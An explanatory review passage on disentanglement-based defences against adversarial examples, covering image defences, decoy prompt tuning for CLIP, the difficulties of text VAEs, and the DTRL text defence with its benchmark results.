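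Neither CD-VAE nor DRRDN seems to have been tested independently with adaptive attacks like those that broke the thirteen defences Tramèr and colleagues examined. Such a test is less urgent for DRRDN, because it is deployed as a plain network. For CD-VAE, an attacker could start with the large-budget check and GRILL, in case the VAE weakens the gradient.

### Successors without a decoder, 2023–2026

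Later work has mostly kept the splitting and dropped the generative model. *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest measurement of what the splitting adds. Its method fine-tunes an ordinarily trained network on attacked images. Two linear layers, D₁ and D₂, turn the network's final features into "intrinsic" features and "confused" features. D₂ learns to produce features that lead to the most probable wrong class, and another loss pushes the intrinsic features away from them. A separate alignment loss keeps the intrinsic features of an attacked image close to the original network's features for the clean image.

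Because D₁ is linear, it can be multiplied into the final classification layer after training. The finished network then has the same architecture as an undefended one, so any gain must come from better weights rather than from a step that confuses the attacker. On CIFAR-10 with a small residual network, fine-tuning alone gave 45.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the disentangler raised this to 46.88%, adding only the alignment loss raised it to 46.81%, and adding both raised it to 47.40%. The disentangler therefore added 1.4 points by itself and 0.6 points on top of the alignment loss. TRADES did better on this network, with 48.52%, but on a larger one the new method reached 51.62% and TRADES 49.22%.

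The separation was again partial. The confused features still predicted the right label for 39% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 58% on CIFAR-100, compared with 66% for the intrinsic features on CIFAR-100.

Hong Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023) object in *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* that neither CD-VAE nor DRRDN explicitly separates robust from non-robust features. They use three encoders instead of two. Robust features must give the right label on clean and attacked images. Non-robust features must give the right label on clean images and a wrong one on attacked images, which is much closer to the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. Domain-specific features only have to show whether an image has been attacked, as the class-irrelevant vector does in DRRDN. Also as in DRRDN, the reconstruction loss applies to features, not pixels.

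They also use the domain-specific features to choose between two classifiers. Images that look clean go to an ordinary classifier and the rest go to a robust one, so accuracy on clean images barely drops. An adaptive attacker could also look for a perturbation that leaves the image looking clean, so that it goes to the undefended classifier.

Other researchers separate out the non-robust features and then correct them instead of discarding them, because they may still contain useful cues. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes this line of work, which starts with a 2023 module called FSR. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies the idea to systems that combine several views of the same object. A small network repairs the adversarial features, and the system adds the repaired version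 back to the clean ones. Discarding or correcting non-robust features can't stop adversarial examples that don't use them, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls "adversarial bugs" and treats as a separate kind.

### Decoy prompts for vision-language models

Researchers have since applied the same idea to vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with short texts like "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning adapts such a model with little compute by replacing the words around the class name with learned vectors and leaving the model unchanged. Adversarial prompt tuning (APT) learns these vectors from attacked images. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found that as training continued, the loss on attacked images stayed stable for the training classes but rose for classes that were not in the training data.

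They blame shortcuts, which are features that happen to resist attacks on the training classes but do not carry over to other classes. In a two-dimensional example, they placed two classes 3 units apart along a meaningful axis and 6 units apart along a shortcut axis. Adversarial training mostly used the shortcut, which had the larger margin. When they reversed the shortcut for new classes, robust accuracy on those classes fell to 0%.

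Their method, ADAPT, trains a target prompt alongside a small pool of decoy prompts. Each decoy learns to classify attacked images correctly while staying away from the meaning of the ordinary handwritten prompt, so that it picks up shortcuts. Writing t for the text embeddings of the target prompt, h for those of the handwritten prompt, and t̄ and d̄ for the class averages of the target and decoy embeddings, the target prompt minimises

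classification loss on attacked images + β · ‖t − h‖₁ + λ · cos²(t̄, d̄)

The second term keeps the target close to the handwritten prompt. The third term disentangles the target from the decoy, and is zero when the two are perpendicular. Only the target prompt is used at test time, so the decoys add no computation to a prediction.

Chen and colleagues support this with a theorem. It assumes that image features divide exactly into a meaningful subspace and a shortcut subspace, and that the handwritten prompts classify the meaningful part with a margin of m. If no target embedding is further than a from its handwritten counterpart, none extends further than b into the shortcut subspace, and the shortcut part of an image is never longer than B, then no change in the shortcuts can alter the prediction as long as

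m > 2a + 2Bb

For example, with m = 0.3, a = 0.05 and B = 1, b must stay below 0.1. The orthogonality loss does not control b directly. It only makes the average target embedding perpendicular to the average embedding of one decoy at a time, but the theorem requires every class's embedding to stay out of the entire shortcut subspace.

Averaged over 11 data sets under PGD with ε = 4/255, ADAPT and APT both scored about 27% on the training classes. On new classes, ADAPT scored 15.7% and APT 11.0%. On clean images of the new classes, ADAPT scored 39.0% and APT 30.1%. However, TeCoA, an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP without prompt tuning, scored 16.1% under attack and 42.2% on clean images for the same new classes. ADAPT therefore mostly avoided damage that prompt tuning would otherwise have done. Results were similar under AutoAttack on ten of the data sets, where APT scored 8.6%, ADAPT 12.6%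 and TeCoA 13.2%. A larger version of ADAPT that also tunes visual prompts scored 13.8%.

The ablation separates the effect of disentangling from that of anchoring better than the 2021 papers did. APT has neither term and scored 11.0% on attacked images of new classes. The score was 12.5% with only the orthogonality term, 13.2% with only the anchoring term, and 15.7% with both. Disentangling added 2.5 points with the anchor in place and 1.6 without it. Still, removing the anchor lowered the score more than removing the orthogonality term did, and a model can stay close to a handwritten prompt without separating anything.

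## Why text is hard for variational autoencoders, 2015–2021

The defences described so far protect image classifiers. Zhao and Mao proposed a defence for text in 2022, and held that generative models took too much computation to train on discrete data. Text is discrete because a sentence is a string of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no word lies halfway between "good" and "great". Researchers blame this discreteness for four problems that have different causes. First, a sampled word passes no gradient back to the network that produced it. Second, a text decoder can learn to ignore the latent code. Third, codes that lie between those of real sentences may decode to nonsense. Fourth, text attacks replace whole words or characters, whereas image attacks change pixel values slightly. By 2020, researchers had workable answers to the first two problems. The third has lasted longer, and improving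 the VAE cannot solve the fourth because it doesn't change how attackers alter text.

### A sampled word passes back no gradient

At each position in a sentence, a text decoder outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and it must then pick one word. Suppose "good" has a probability of 0.60 and "fine" 0.40, and the decoder picks the more probable word. Raising 0.60 to 0.61 still produces "good", so the derivative is zero. The output changes only where two words tie, and there it jumps from one word to the other. Picking words at random causes the same difficulty.

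A text VAE can still be trained. The reconstruction term of the ELBO is the log-probability of the words in the training sentence, which are already known. The decoder is usually trained with teacher forcing, which gives it the true previous words instead of its own outputs. Only the latent code is sampled, and it is Gaussian, so gradients flow from the loss into the encoder as they do for images. The problem doesn't arise for a classifier that works on the latent code either.

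The missing gradient matters when another network takes the generated text as input. A purifier for text would rewrite a suspicious sentence and pass the new version to a classifier. Training the two together, as Kaiwen Yang and colleagues did with CD-VAE, would require passing the classifier's gradient through the rewritten words. An attacker trying to differentiate through the purifier faces the same obstacle, so a text purifier could easily look more robust than it is. *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (2017) similarly argues that a system can learn to alter images directly but has to work through the latent space to change the style of a text.

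Gumbel-softmax supplies an approximate gradient. It starts from an exact way of sampling a word, the Gumbel-max trick, which *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) sets out in two steps. For each word j with probability π_j, draw a random number u_j between 0 and 1 and compute g_j = −log(−log u_j). Then choose the word with the largest value of log π_j + g_j. This separates the randomness from the probabilities, as the reparameterisation trick does for a Gaussian, but choosing the largest value is still a jump. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) replaces the choice with a smooth set of weights:

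weight of word j = exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp((log π_k + g_k)/τ)

Suppose three words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the draws of g are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. Adding each draw to the log of its word's probability gives −0.31, −0.10 and −2.60, so exact sampling picks the second word. With the temperature τ set to 1, the weights are 0.43, 0.53 and 0.04. With τ = 0.1, they are 0.11, 0.89 and almost 0. Gradients can pass through these weights, but the next network receives a blend of three words, which never occurs in real text. Lowering τ brings the blend closer to a single word, but the weights then hardly respond to the probabilities except near a tie, where they change abruptly, much as the choice of word does in exact sampling.

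Vector quantisation applies a similar remedy to the latent code. The VQ-VAE, introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a learned table, the codebook. This step has no gradient, so training copies the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output as if the replacement had not happened. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the same approximation to attack purifiers. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that the copied gradients are biased but effective.

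Quantisation also makes it harder for the code to lose its information. If the prior gives all K codebook entries the same probability, the KL penalty is log K for every input, or about 6.2 nats for K = 512, so it no longer rewards an empty code. *Hierarchical Quantized Representations for Script Generation* (2018) points out that training can then leave out this constant. However, many codebook entries may receive no gradient and fall out of use, a failure called codebook collapse that *VP-VAE* (2026) still tries to fix. Quantising the code does not give the output words a gradient, so a text purifier would still need something like Gumbel-softmax.

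### Decoders that ignore the code

A text decoder normally predicts each word from the code and all the words before it:

p(x|z) = p(x₁|z) · p(x₂|x₁, z) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂, z) · …

After "I went to the store to buy some", the word "groceries" is a good guess even without a code. Information in the code adds at least as many nats to the KL penalty as it can remove from the reconstruction loss, so using the code doesn't improve the objective if the decoder can already model sentences well from the previous words. Early image VAEs avoided this problem because their decoders predicted each pixel separately, so any relation between pixels had to come through the code.

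Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues built an early VAE for sentences in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015). Its encoder and decoder were LSTMs, networks that process a sentence one word at a time. In nearly all their first training runs, the KL penalty fell to zero and the model became an ordinary language model. They attributed this partly to noise in the sampled codes. Because the codes are unreliable, the decoder first learns to ignore them, and then almost no gradient reaches the encoder.

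They tried two remedies. KL annealing starts with no KL penalty and gradually raises its weight to 1, so the encoder can learn to store information in the code before the full penalty applies. Word dropout replaces some of the previous words with an "unknown" marker, which makes the decoder rely more on the code. At the extreme, the decoder receives no previous words. The table gives losses in nats per sentence on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Lower losses are better, and the VAE figures are upper bounds.

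| Decoder | Language model without a code | VAE | KL part of the VAE's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives previous words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Receives no previous words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

Two nats can pick out one of about seven equally likely options, and fifteen nats one of about three million. The second decoder therefore used the code much more, but it was a far worse model of English. Bowman and colleagues point out one advantage of the second decoder. It never takes in its own sampled words, so the whole process of generating a sentence is differentiable.

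He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, traced collapse to a difference in speed between the two networks. They wrote the ELBO in another form:

ELBO = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

Here p(z|x) is the ideal distribution over codes for the input, given the current decoder. As the decoder starts to use the code early in training, this distribution moves away from the prior, and the encoder's distribution, q(z|x), is slow to follow. The KL term penalises the mismatch, and the decoder can remove it by going back to ignoring the code. He et al. observed this sequence in a small model with a one-dimensional code. To prevent it, they update the encoder repeatedly, usually 30 to 100 times, before each decoder update. They return to normal training once the information in the code stops rising, usually after fewer than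 five passes through the data.

They obtained these results, again in nats, on questions and answers from Yahoo. The figure for the convolutional decoder, a weaker network than the LSTM, comes from earlier work they cite.

| Model | Loss | KL | Information in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a code | 328.0 | – | – |
| VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VAE with annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
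| VAE with a convolutional decoder | at most 332.1 | 10.0 | – |
| β-VAE, β = 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 | 3.3 |
| VAE with extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 3.0 |

Annealing alone did not prevent collapse. The extra updates worked without making the model fit the text much worse, but training took 2.2 times as long on Yahoo and 3.7 times as long on Yelp restaurant reviews. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) argues that this is too slow and instead normalises the encoder's means across each batch so that they can't all shrink to zero, which adds almost no training time.

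Collapse depends more on the decoder than on whether the data is discrete. He and colleagues also trained a VAE on images of handwritten characters, with a decoder that predicts each pixel from the previous ones, and its KL was only 1.5 nats. Text decoders almost always work this way, which conflicts with the image defences. Willetts and colleagues made image VAEs more robust by raising β above 1, but on Yahoo the code was already empty at β = 0.8. A penalty strong enough to protect an image VAE could therefore leave a text VAE with an empty code.

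A classifier needs little information from the code. Labeling a review as positive or negative takes at most 0.69 nats, and a loss that rewards predicting the label will push that information into the code whatever the decoder does. In a code with two blocks, collapse is mainly a risk for the second block, which depends on reconstruction alone. If that block is empty, the model has nowhere to put the information it is supposed to separate from the label.

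Pre-trained models made collapse easier to avoid. In *Optimus*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2020) combined BERT as the encoder with GPT-2 as the decoder and trained the resulting model on about two million sentences from Wikipedia. They repeated the annealing over ten cycles, keeping the KL penalty off for the first half of each cycle, raising it over the next quarter, and holding it at full strength for the last quarter. They also stopped penalising any code dimension whose KL was already below a threshold λ.

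With λ = 0.05, Optimus had lower perplexity than GPT-2 on three of four data sets. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. The difference was largest on short, repetitive image captions, where perplexity fell from 19.7 to 13.5. With λ = 0.5, the code kept its information largely because its 32 dimensions could hold up to 16 nats without penalty, and on Yelp the KL was 15.1. Li and colleagues nonetheless wrote that practitioners by then rarely used VAEs for language, since BERT and GPT models performed so well without them.

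### Gaps between the codes

A code that carries information can still be hard to use if the code space has gaps like those Willetts and colleagues described for images. Bowman and colleagues showed what a text decoder does in such gaps by encoding a sentence about buying groceries and one about horses with an ordinary autoencoder, then decoding points on the line between the two codes. One result was "horses are to buy any groceries". A VAE's noise and prior are meant to fill these gaps.

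In *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019) trained a β-VAE on Yelp reviews, with β = 0.35 and the extra encoder updates that He and colleagues had proposed. One of the 80 code dimensions predicted by itself, with about 75% accuracy, whether a review was positive, so changing its value should have turned a complaint into praise. When they shifted it by one standard deviation for a review of a pizza "lacking in flavor", the result was still a complaint, now about a pizza "lacking in pittsburgh sauce". Moving the dimension to its extreme value produced praise for the service and for food that was "top notch in charlotte", but the review no longer mentioned the pizza.

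To find out why, Xu and colleagues estimated how densely the training sentences' codes covered each part of the space. The further they moved a code, the fewer training codes there tended to be near it. They then mapped the region that holds nearly all the codes. This region was one connected piece for a model trained on images, but for text it was split into many separate pieces at every level of detail they tried.

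The remedies for collapse can make the gaps worse. The average KL penalty equals the information in the code plus the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. In He and colleagues' β-VAE with β = 0.2, the KL was 19.1 nats and the information only 3.3, so the mismatch was about 15.8 nats. With extra encoder updates, the mismatch was about 2.6 nats. A low β lets the encoder place codes far from the prior, which leaves much of the space that the prior covers without training codes.

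Xu and colleagues' own solution, CP-VAE, splits the code into two blocks and confines the mean of one block to a small region:

μ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_K e_K, with all p_i ≥ 0 and p₁ + … + p_K = 1

The vectors e_i, which form the corners of the region, are trained to be perpendicular to one another. With K = 3, the region is a triangle, and moving from one corner to another never leaves it. An extra loss term encourages the codes to fill the region. After this change, codes moved within the region stayed in well-covered areas. The edited sentence described the pizza as "delicious" but was slightly ungrammatical.

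*On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (2021) criticises earlier work for studying only the encoder and not testing whether the holes are vacant. It finds that holes are densely distributed throughout the latent space. This is a problem for a text purifier, which has to decode whatever code an attacked sentence produces, even if the code falls in a hole and decodes to nonsense. A system that only classifies the code avoids generating nonsense, but its classifier has no training examples in the holes either.

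### Attacks that replace whole words

A text attacker replaces words with synonyms or changes characters, for example by writing "terrib1e" for "terrible". These changes are discrete, so there is no continuous ε-ball to search. Usually, the number of changes is limited and the meaning must stay the same to a human reader.

Consider a sentence of 20 words, each with 10 acceptable synonyms. The attacker can keep each word or use one of its synonyms, which gives 11 options per position and

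11²⁰ ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁰

candidate sentences. At a million sentences per second, checking them all would take about 21 million years. An attacker doesn't need to, since a greedy search can try the 200 possible single swaps, keep the most damaging, and repeat. A limit on the number of swaps also shrinks the set quickly. With at most two swaps there are 19,201 candidates, including the original, and a defender could check every one of them. With at most four there are about 50 million. No such count is possible for a continuous ball of images.

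Each of these swaps can be a large jump for the model. A text model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for every word. Suppose the vectors of "terrific" and "tremendous" both have length 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. The distance between them is

√(5² + 5² − 2 · 5 · 5 · 0.6) ≈ 4.5

which is almost the length of the vectors themselves. The other 19 words have not moved at all. In an image attack with ε = 0.03, by contrast, every pixel may move, but only by 3% of its range. A word swap has more in common with the ℓ0 attacks on MNIST, which change a few pixels by any amount and which defeated the adversarially trained network in Schott and colleagues' tests.

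Adding noise works less well against jumps of this size. Noise somewhat larger than an image perturbation makes the original and attacked images nearly indistinguishable, so averaging the classifier's answers over many noisy copies gives almost the same result for both. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves the two words about nine standard deviations apart. Noise large enough to merge them would also merge words with different meanings. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings can be as close together as those of two synonyms. Camuto and colleagues' guarantee for VAEs has the same limitation, because it covers every change up to a certain size, and even the smallest possible word swap may be larger.

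The substituted word is also a normal word, so a purifier has no obvious target like the static in an image. For example, "tremendous" looks no more suspicious than "terrific". Attacks that change characters can also change the sentence's length, because a misspelt word may map to an "unknown" marker or split into several pieces. A text defence therefore has to give similar codes to inputs that are far apart but mean the same thing.

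### Separating style from content

Researchers who tried to disentangle text before 2022 mostly wanted to rewrite it. John, Bahuleyan and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, split the code of a review into a style block of 8 numbers and a content block of 128. By "style" they meant whether the review was positive or negative, so their style block was a label block of the kind used in image defences. Besides the autoencoder's own loss, they used four others:

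- A classifier learns to predict the sentiment from the style block.
- A second classifier tries to predict the sentiment from the content block, and the encoder learns to keep it uncertain.
- Another network predicts the review's words from the content block, leaving out sentiment words and common words such as "the".
- A fourth network tries to predict those words from the style block, and the encoder again learns to prevent it.

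On Yelp, a classifier predicted sentiment with 97.4% accuracy from the VAE's style block and 69.7% from its content block, compared with 60.2% from always guessing the more common sentiment. The separation was poorer on Amazon reviews, with 81.0% accuracy from style and 69.3% from content, compared with 51.2% from the same guessing rule. An autoencoder without sampling separated the two blocks slightly better on both data sets, so the variational part did not cause the separation.

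The VAE was better than the ordinary autoencoder at rewriting reviews. To reverse a review's sentiment, John and colleagues kept its content block and inserted the average style block of reviews with the opposite sentiment. A separate classifier assigned the intended sentiment to 93.4% of Yelp reviews rewritten with the VAE, 88.3% with the ordinary autoencoder, and 10.6% with the autoencoding loss alone. The system changed "the desserts were very bland" to "very good", but it also turned a complaint about a bed of lettuce and spinach into praise for "a huge assortment of flavors". A purifier that changed the content this much could create new errors, even in texts as short as these reviews, which had at most 15 words.

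Cheng, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replaced the competing classifiers with a direct penalty on the information that the style code s and content code c share. For a sentence x with sentiment label y, they minimise

I(s; c) − I(c; x) − I(s; y)

The last two terms keep the content code informative about the sentence and the style code informative about the label. The first can't be computed exactly, so they derived an upper bound. A small network learns to predict a sentence's style code from its content code. The bound compares how well the network predicts the style code from the matching content code with how well it does so from other sentences' content codes. If the matching code is no more helpful than the others, the estimate is zero.

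The table shows the effect of each term when the system reverses the sentiment of Yelp reviews. The content preservation score measures how much of the original wording survives, and higher is better.

| Training loss | Sentiment reversed | Content preservation |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 52.1% | 20.8 |
| VAE + label term | 86.1% | 16.4 |
| VAE + content term | 50.2% | 36.3 |
| VAE + both terms | 79.1% | 27.5 |
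| VAE + both terms + penalty on shared information | 85.7% | 35.2 |

The label term accounts for most of the accuracy, but it damages the content. Adding the content term recovers some content but loses some accuracy. With the penalty on shared information, the model nearly matches the best result in each column. This is clearer evidence that a separation term helps than the 2021 image defences provided. But the benefit is for rewriting, and neither Cheng and colleagues nor John and colleagues measured accuracy under attack.

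All of this work relied on sentiment labels. In *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021) tested VAEs without labels, using artificial sentences whose factors they knew exactly. One set described people's occupations, cities and years, combining 40 names, 20 occupations, 30 cities and 10 years in three sentence patterns. This gave 720,000 sentences, and identifying one of them takes about 13.5 nats of information.

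Even on this data, the plain VAE collapsed, with a KL of 0.02 nats. A β-VAE with β = 0.2 reached 4.25 nats but used only one of its four code dimensions, so it could not have given each of the four factors its own dimension. A model that encourages sparse codes, with most values near zero, used about three dimensions and did best on this data, but it lost that advantage on a second dataset with more varied grammar. Six disentanglement scores often disagreed, and results varied so much across five training runs of the same model that no method was clearly best. Locatello and colleagues had found the same instability on images.

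Zhang and colleagues also trained models on strings of four symbols that could vary independently, then moved gradually from one latent code to another. In an ideal model, each of the four symbols would change with its own dimension. The two best-scoring models changed only the first symbol, or the first and second. So without labels, text VAEs could not reliably separate factors even in sentences built from templates.

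### Text autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

Language models have since made text autoencoders much stronger. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes pre-trained Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT, as the common choice for both encoder and decoder. Most such VAEs still use a Gaussian prior. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025), a survey of these models, cites LlamaVAE and a systematic study of using language VAEs to disentangle reasoning rules.

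In *LaDiR* (2025), the encoder, a fine-tuned large language model, compresses written reasoning into a few latent vectors, and the decoder is a frozen large language model. Training uses teacher forcing, so the non-differentiability of words isn't a problem. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses compressed vectors to generate text in fewer steps. *TextLDM* (2026) trains a diffusion model on a VAE's codes. All its VAEs reconstruct text almost perfectly, but the quality of generated text depends on how the code space is organised. Aligning the encoder with an existing language model improved that quality substantially, while enlarging the VAE beyond 350 million parameters brought no consistent gain.

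In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived a threshold for posterior collapse. The code stops carrying information about the input when the decoder's assumed noise variance exceeds the data's largest variance in any direction. This criterion doesn't apply directly to text, because a decoder that outputs word probabilities has no such noise variance.

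Gaps also remain in the latent space. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) decodes the midpoint between pairs of sentences. The midpoint between a sentence about a tabby cat with a novel and one about a golden retriever with a newspaper decodes to a fluent sentence about a "golden cat" with a novel. This pair is an easier test because its sentences differ in only a few words. The midpoint between a sentence about a violinist and one about a magician decodes to text that ends in "the audience complete silence surprise".

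A decoder that reproduces every word also reproduces the attacker's substitutions, so better reconstruction is not enough for a defence. To undo the substitutions, the latent code would have to discard the difference between "terrific" and "tremendous", which the reconstruction loss penalises. A second block of the code could hold the choice of synonym, provided that the classifier never uses that block. Zhao and Mao's defence, DTRL, keeps this separation but drops the decoder, while later work uses diffusion models to clean the text.

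## Disentangling text without a generative model, 2022–2026

In *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao and Mao (2022) argue that earlier disentangling defences dealt only with images and mainly used VAEs, though of the image defences they mention, only CD-VAE has one. They argue that generative models suit the small, continuous changes of an image attack but struggle with the discrete changes of a text attack "due to their overwhelming training costs". They neither measure these costs nor cite a source for them. Their method, DTRL, separates robust from non-robust features without regenerating the text.

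### Deriving the objective

The derivation starts from the variation of information, a distance between two random variables:

VI(U; V) = H(U) + H(V) − 2 · I(U; V)

H is entropy, the amount of information in a variable, and I is mutual information. The distance is zero when each variable determines the other. It obeys the triangle inequality, so for a text X, a robust code z_r and a non-robust code z_n,

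VI(X; z_r) + VI(X; z_n) ≥ VI(z_r; z_n)

Writing out the definitions shows that the left side exceeds the right by

2 · [I(z_r; z_n) − I(z_r; X) − I(z_n; X)] + 2 · H(X)

Zhao and Mao treat this excess as the degree of disentanglement. H(X) is fixed for a given data set, so they try to minimise the part in brackets. It is low when the two codes share little information and each contains a lot of information about the text.

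However, when each code is a fixed function of the text, the excess depends only on how much of the text is missing from the two codes taken together, not on whether they are disentangled. Suppose a text consists of three independent bits, which record its sentiment, its topic and whether someone has attacked it. If z_r holds the sentiment and z_n the other two, the brackets contain 0 − 1 − 2 = −3 bits and the excess is zero. If z_n holds all three, the brackets contain 1 − 1 − 3 = −3 bits and the excess is still zero, although z_n now duplicates everything in z_r. To minimise the excess, one would want something like a decoder, which checks that the codes preserve the text.

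The separation comes from the next step, which introduces labels. Y is the task label, such as positive or negative, and Y′ records whether a text is natural or adversarial. A code can't contain more information about a label than it contains about the text, so replacing the last two terms in the brackets gives an upper bound:

I(z_r; z_n) − I(z_r; Y) − I(z_n; Y′)

DTRL minimises this expression, which does penalise duplication. In the example, storing the sentiment in z_r and the attack in z_n gives 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 bits. Copying the sentiment into z_n as well raises this to −1. Leaving the topic out of both codes adds no penalty, which is why DTRL needs no decoder.

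Zhao and Mao acknowledge that the bound is loose. Two yes-or-no labels contain at most 2 bits, or about 1.4 nats, whereas the language model in Bowman and colleagues' experiments needed about 100 nats per sentence. The final objective is reasonable, but the inequality it was derived from gives it little support.

It also departs from Ilyas and colleagues' meaning of "non-robust". As in the image defence DRRDN, the non-robust code learns to recognise attacks.

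### Three small networks in place of a decoder

BERT, a pre-trained language model with 110 million parameters, turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers. Two small networks reduce this vector to z_r and z_n, which have 32 numbers each in the best models for two of the three data sets. Three more networks estimate the terms of the objective:

- The task classifier predicts the task label from z_r.
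- The domain classifier predicts from z_n whether the text is natural or adversarial.
- The discriminator receives one code of each kind and learns to tell whether they come from the same text or from two different ones.

As in FactorVAE, the encoders learn to make matching pairs hard for the discriminator to distinguish from shuffled ones, which pushes the two codes towards independence. Based on the layer sizes Zhao and Mao list, the additions have about 1.8 million parameters, less than 2% of BERT's total. At test time, the prediction uses only z_r.

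The domain classifier must be trained on adversarial examples, so Zhao and Mao first attacked a fine-tuned BERT on its own training data. They used DeepWordBug, which inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes characters, and TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. On MR, a set of about 9,000 short film reviews, DeepWordBug produced 7,878 examples and TextFooler produced 9,065.

The discriminator makes training delicate. With small batches, robustness was low and unstable. Larger codes improved accuracy on clean text, but codes that were too large reduced robustness.

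### Results on BERT

Zhao and Mao tested on MR, on SST-2 (also film reviews) and on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They again used the attacks DeepWordBug and TextFooler, which query a model repeatedly and keep the changes that harm its predictions most. The table gives accuracy in percent. Data augmentation means ordinary training on a mixture of clean and attacked texts. TA-VAT is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the word embeddings. DisenIB is an image method with a decoder, which Zhao and Mao adapted to text.

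| Method | MR, clean | MR, DeepWordBug | MR, TextFooler | SST-2, DeepWordBug | SST-2, TextFooler | SNLI, DeepWordBug | SNLI, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.5 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 17.7 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Data augmentation | 82.8 | 16.6 | 7.1 | 24.4 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 5.1 |
| TA-VAT | 89.4 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 20.5 | 7.8 | 12.9 | 3.6 |
| DisenIB, text version | 85.0 | 20.9 | 8.5 | 29.8 | 8.7 | 13.9 | 7.3 |
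| DTRL | 87.0 | 35.0 | 19.3 | 40.8 | 17.8 | 24.1 | 14.6 |

DTRL is the most robust in every column, and its clean accuracy is close to BERT's. On MR, it more than doubles BERT's accuracy under DeepWordBug and more than quadruples it under TextFooler. But TextFooler still succeeded on more than three-quarters of the reviews that DTRL had classified correctly.

These attacks can be rough. In one example, TextFooler changed "the most hopelessly monotonous film of the year" to "the most lethally fanfare film of the year", which few readers would accept as a paraphrase. BERT then classified the review as positive, while DTRL still correctly classified it as negative.

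The comparison with data augmentation is the best evidence that DTRL's design contributes something, because both methods used adversarial examples from the same two attacks. On MR, DTRL scored 18.4 points higher than data augmentation under DeepWordBug. But the experiments can't show which part of the design is responsible. The ablation on SST-2 reuses four rows of the main results: DTRL, DisenIB, data augmentation and plain BERT. Going from DTRL to data augmentation removes both the domain classifier and the discriminator. A version with the domain classifier but no discriminator would show whether making the codes independent helps, but Zhao and Mao do not report one.

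The training procedures may also have differed. As written, the algorithm trains DTRL's task classifier only on the original texts, but the ablation implies that it also trains on attacked ones. The appendix lists ten passes through SST-2 for every method, but only 400 training steps for the best DTRL model. At 64 texts per step, that is 25,600 texts, less than half of one pass. Zhao and Mao also chose the best version of each model by its accuracy on the test set, which tends to inflate all the results.

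The separation was also incomplete. Zhao and Mao plotted the two codes in two dimensions, and even in these plots, which they describe as cherry-picked, the robust codes grouped by whether a text had been attacked as well as by sentiment.

### DisenIB, the one generative rival

Pan, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, designed DisenIB to solve a problem with the ordinary information bottleneck. They prove that stronger compression always costs the bottleneck some information about the label. DisenIB therefore uses two codes, T for the label and S for everything else, and minimises

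−I(T; Y) − I(X; S, Y) + I(S; T)

The first term trains T to predict the label. The second requires a decoder to rebuild the input from S and the true label, so S must hold the information missing from the label. The third keeps the two codes independent, using the kind of discriminator DTRL later adopted. Pan and colleagues prove that at the optimum T contains exactly the information in the label.

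An MNIST label contains 2.30 nats of information. When codes were compressed to that size, DisenIB's code kept 2.17 nats about the label on test images, while those of the four older bottleneck methods kept between 1.95 and 1.99. Under the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, DisenIB was 67.8% accurate and none of the others exceeded 9.9%. However, that attack takes a single step, and earlier bottleneck models also looked robust until Korshunova and colleagues attacked them with many steps and restarts.

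For text, Zhao and Mao replaced the convolutional decoder with a recurrent network that predicts the words. DisenIB then outperformed all the methods without disentangling in four of the six tests under attack, the exceptions being SST-2 under TextFooler and SNLI under DeepWordBug. It lost 1.5 to 2.4 points of clean accuracy. These results show that a disentangling method with a text decoder can be trained on these data sets and can give some protection without using adversarial examples.

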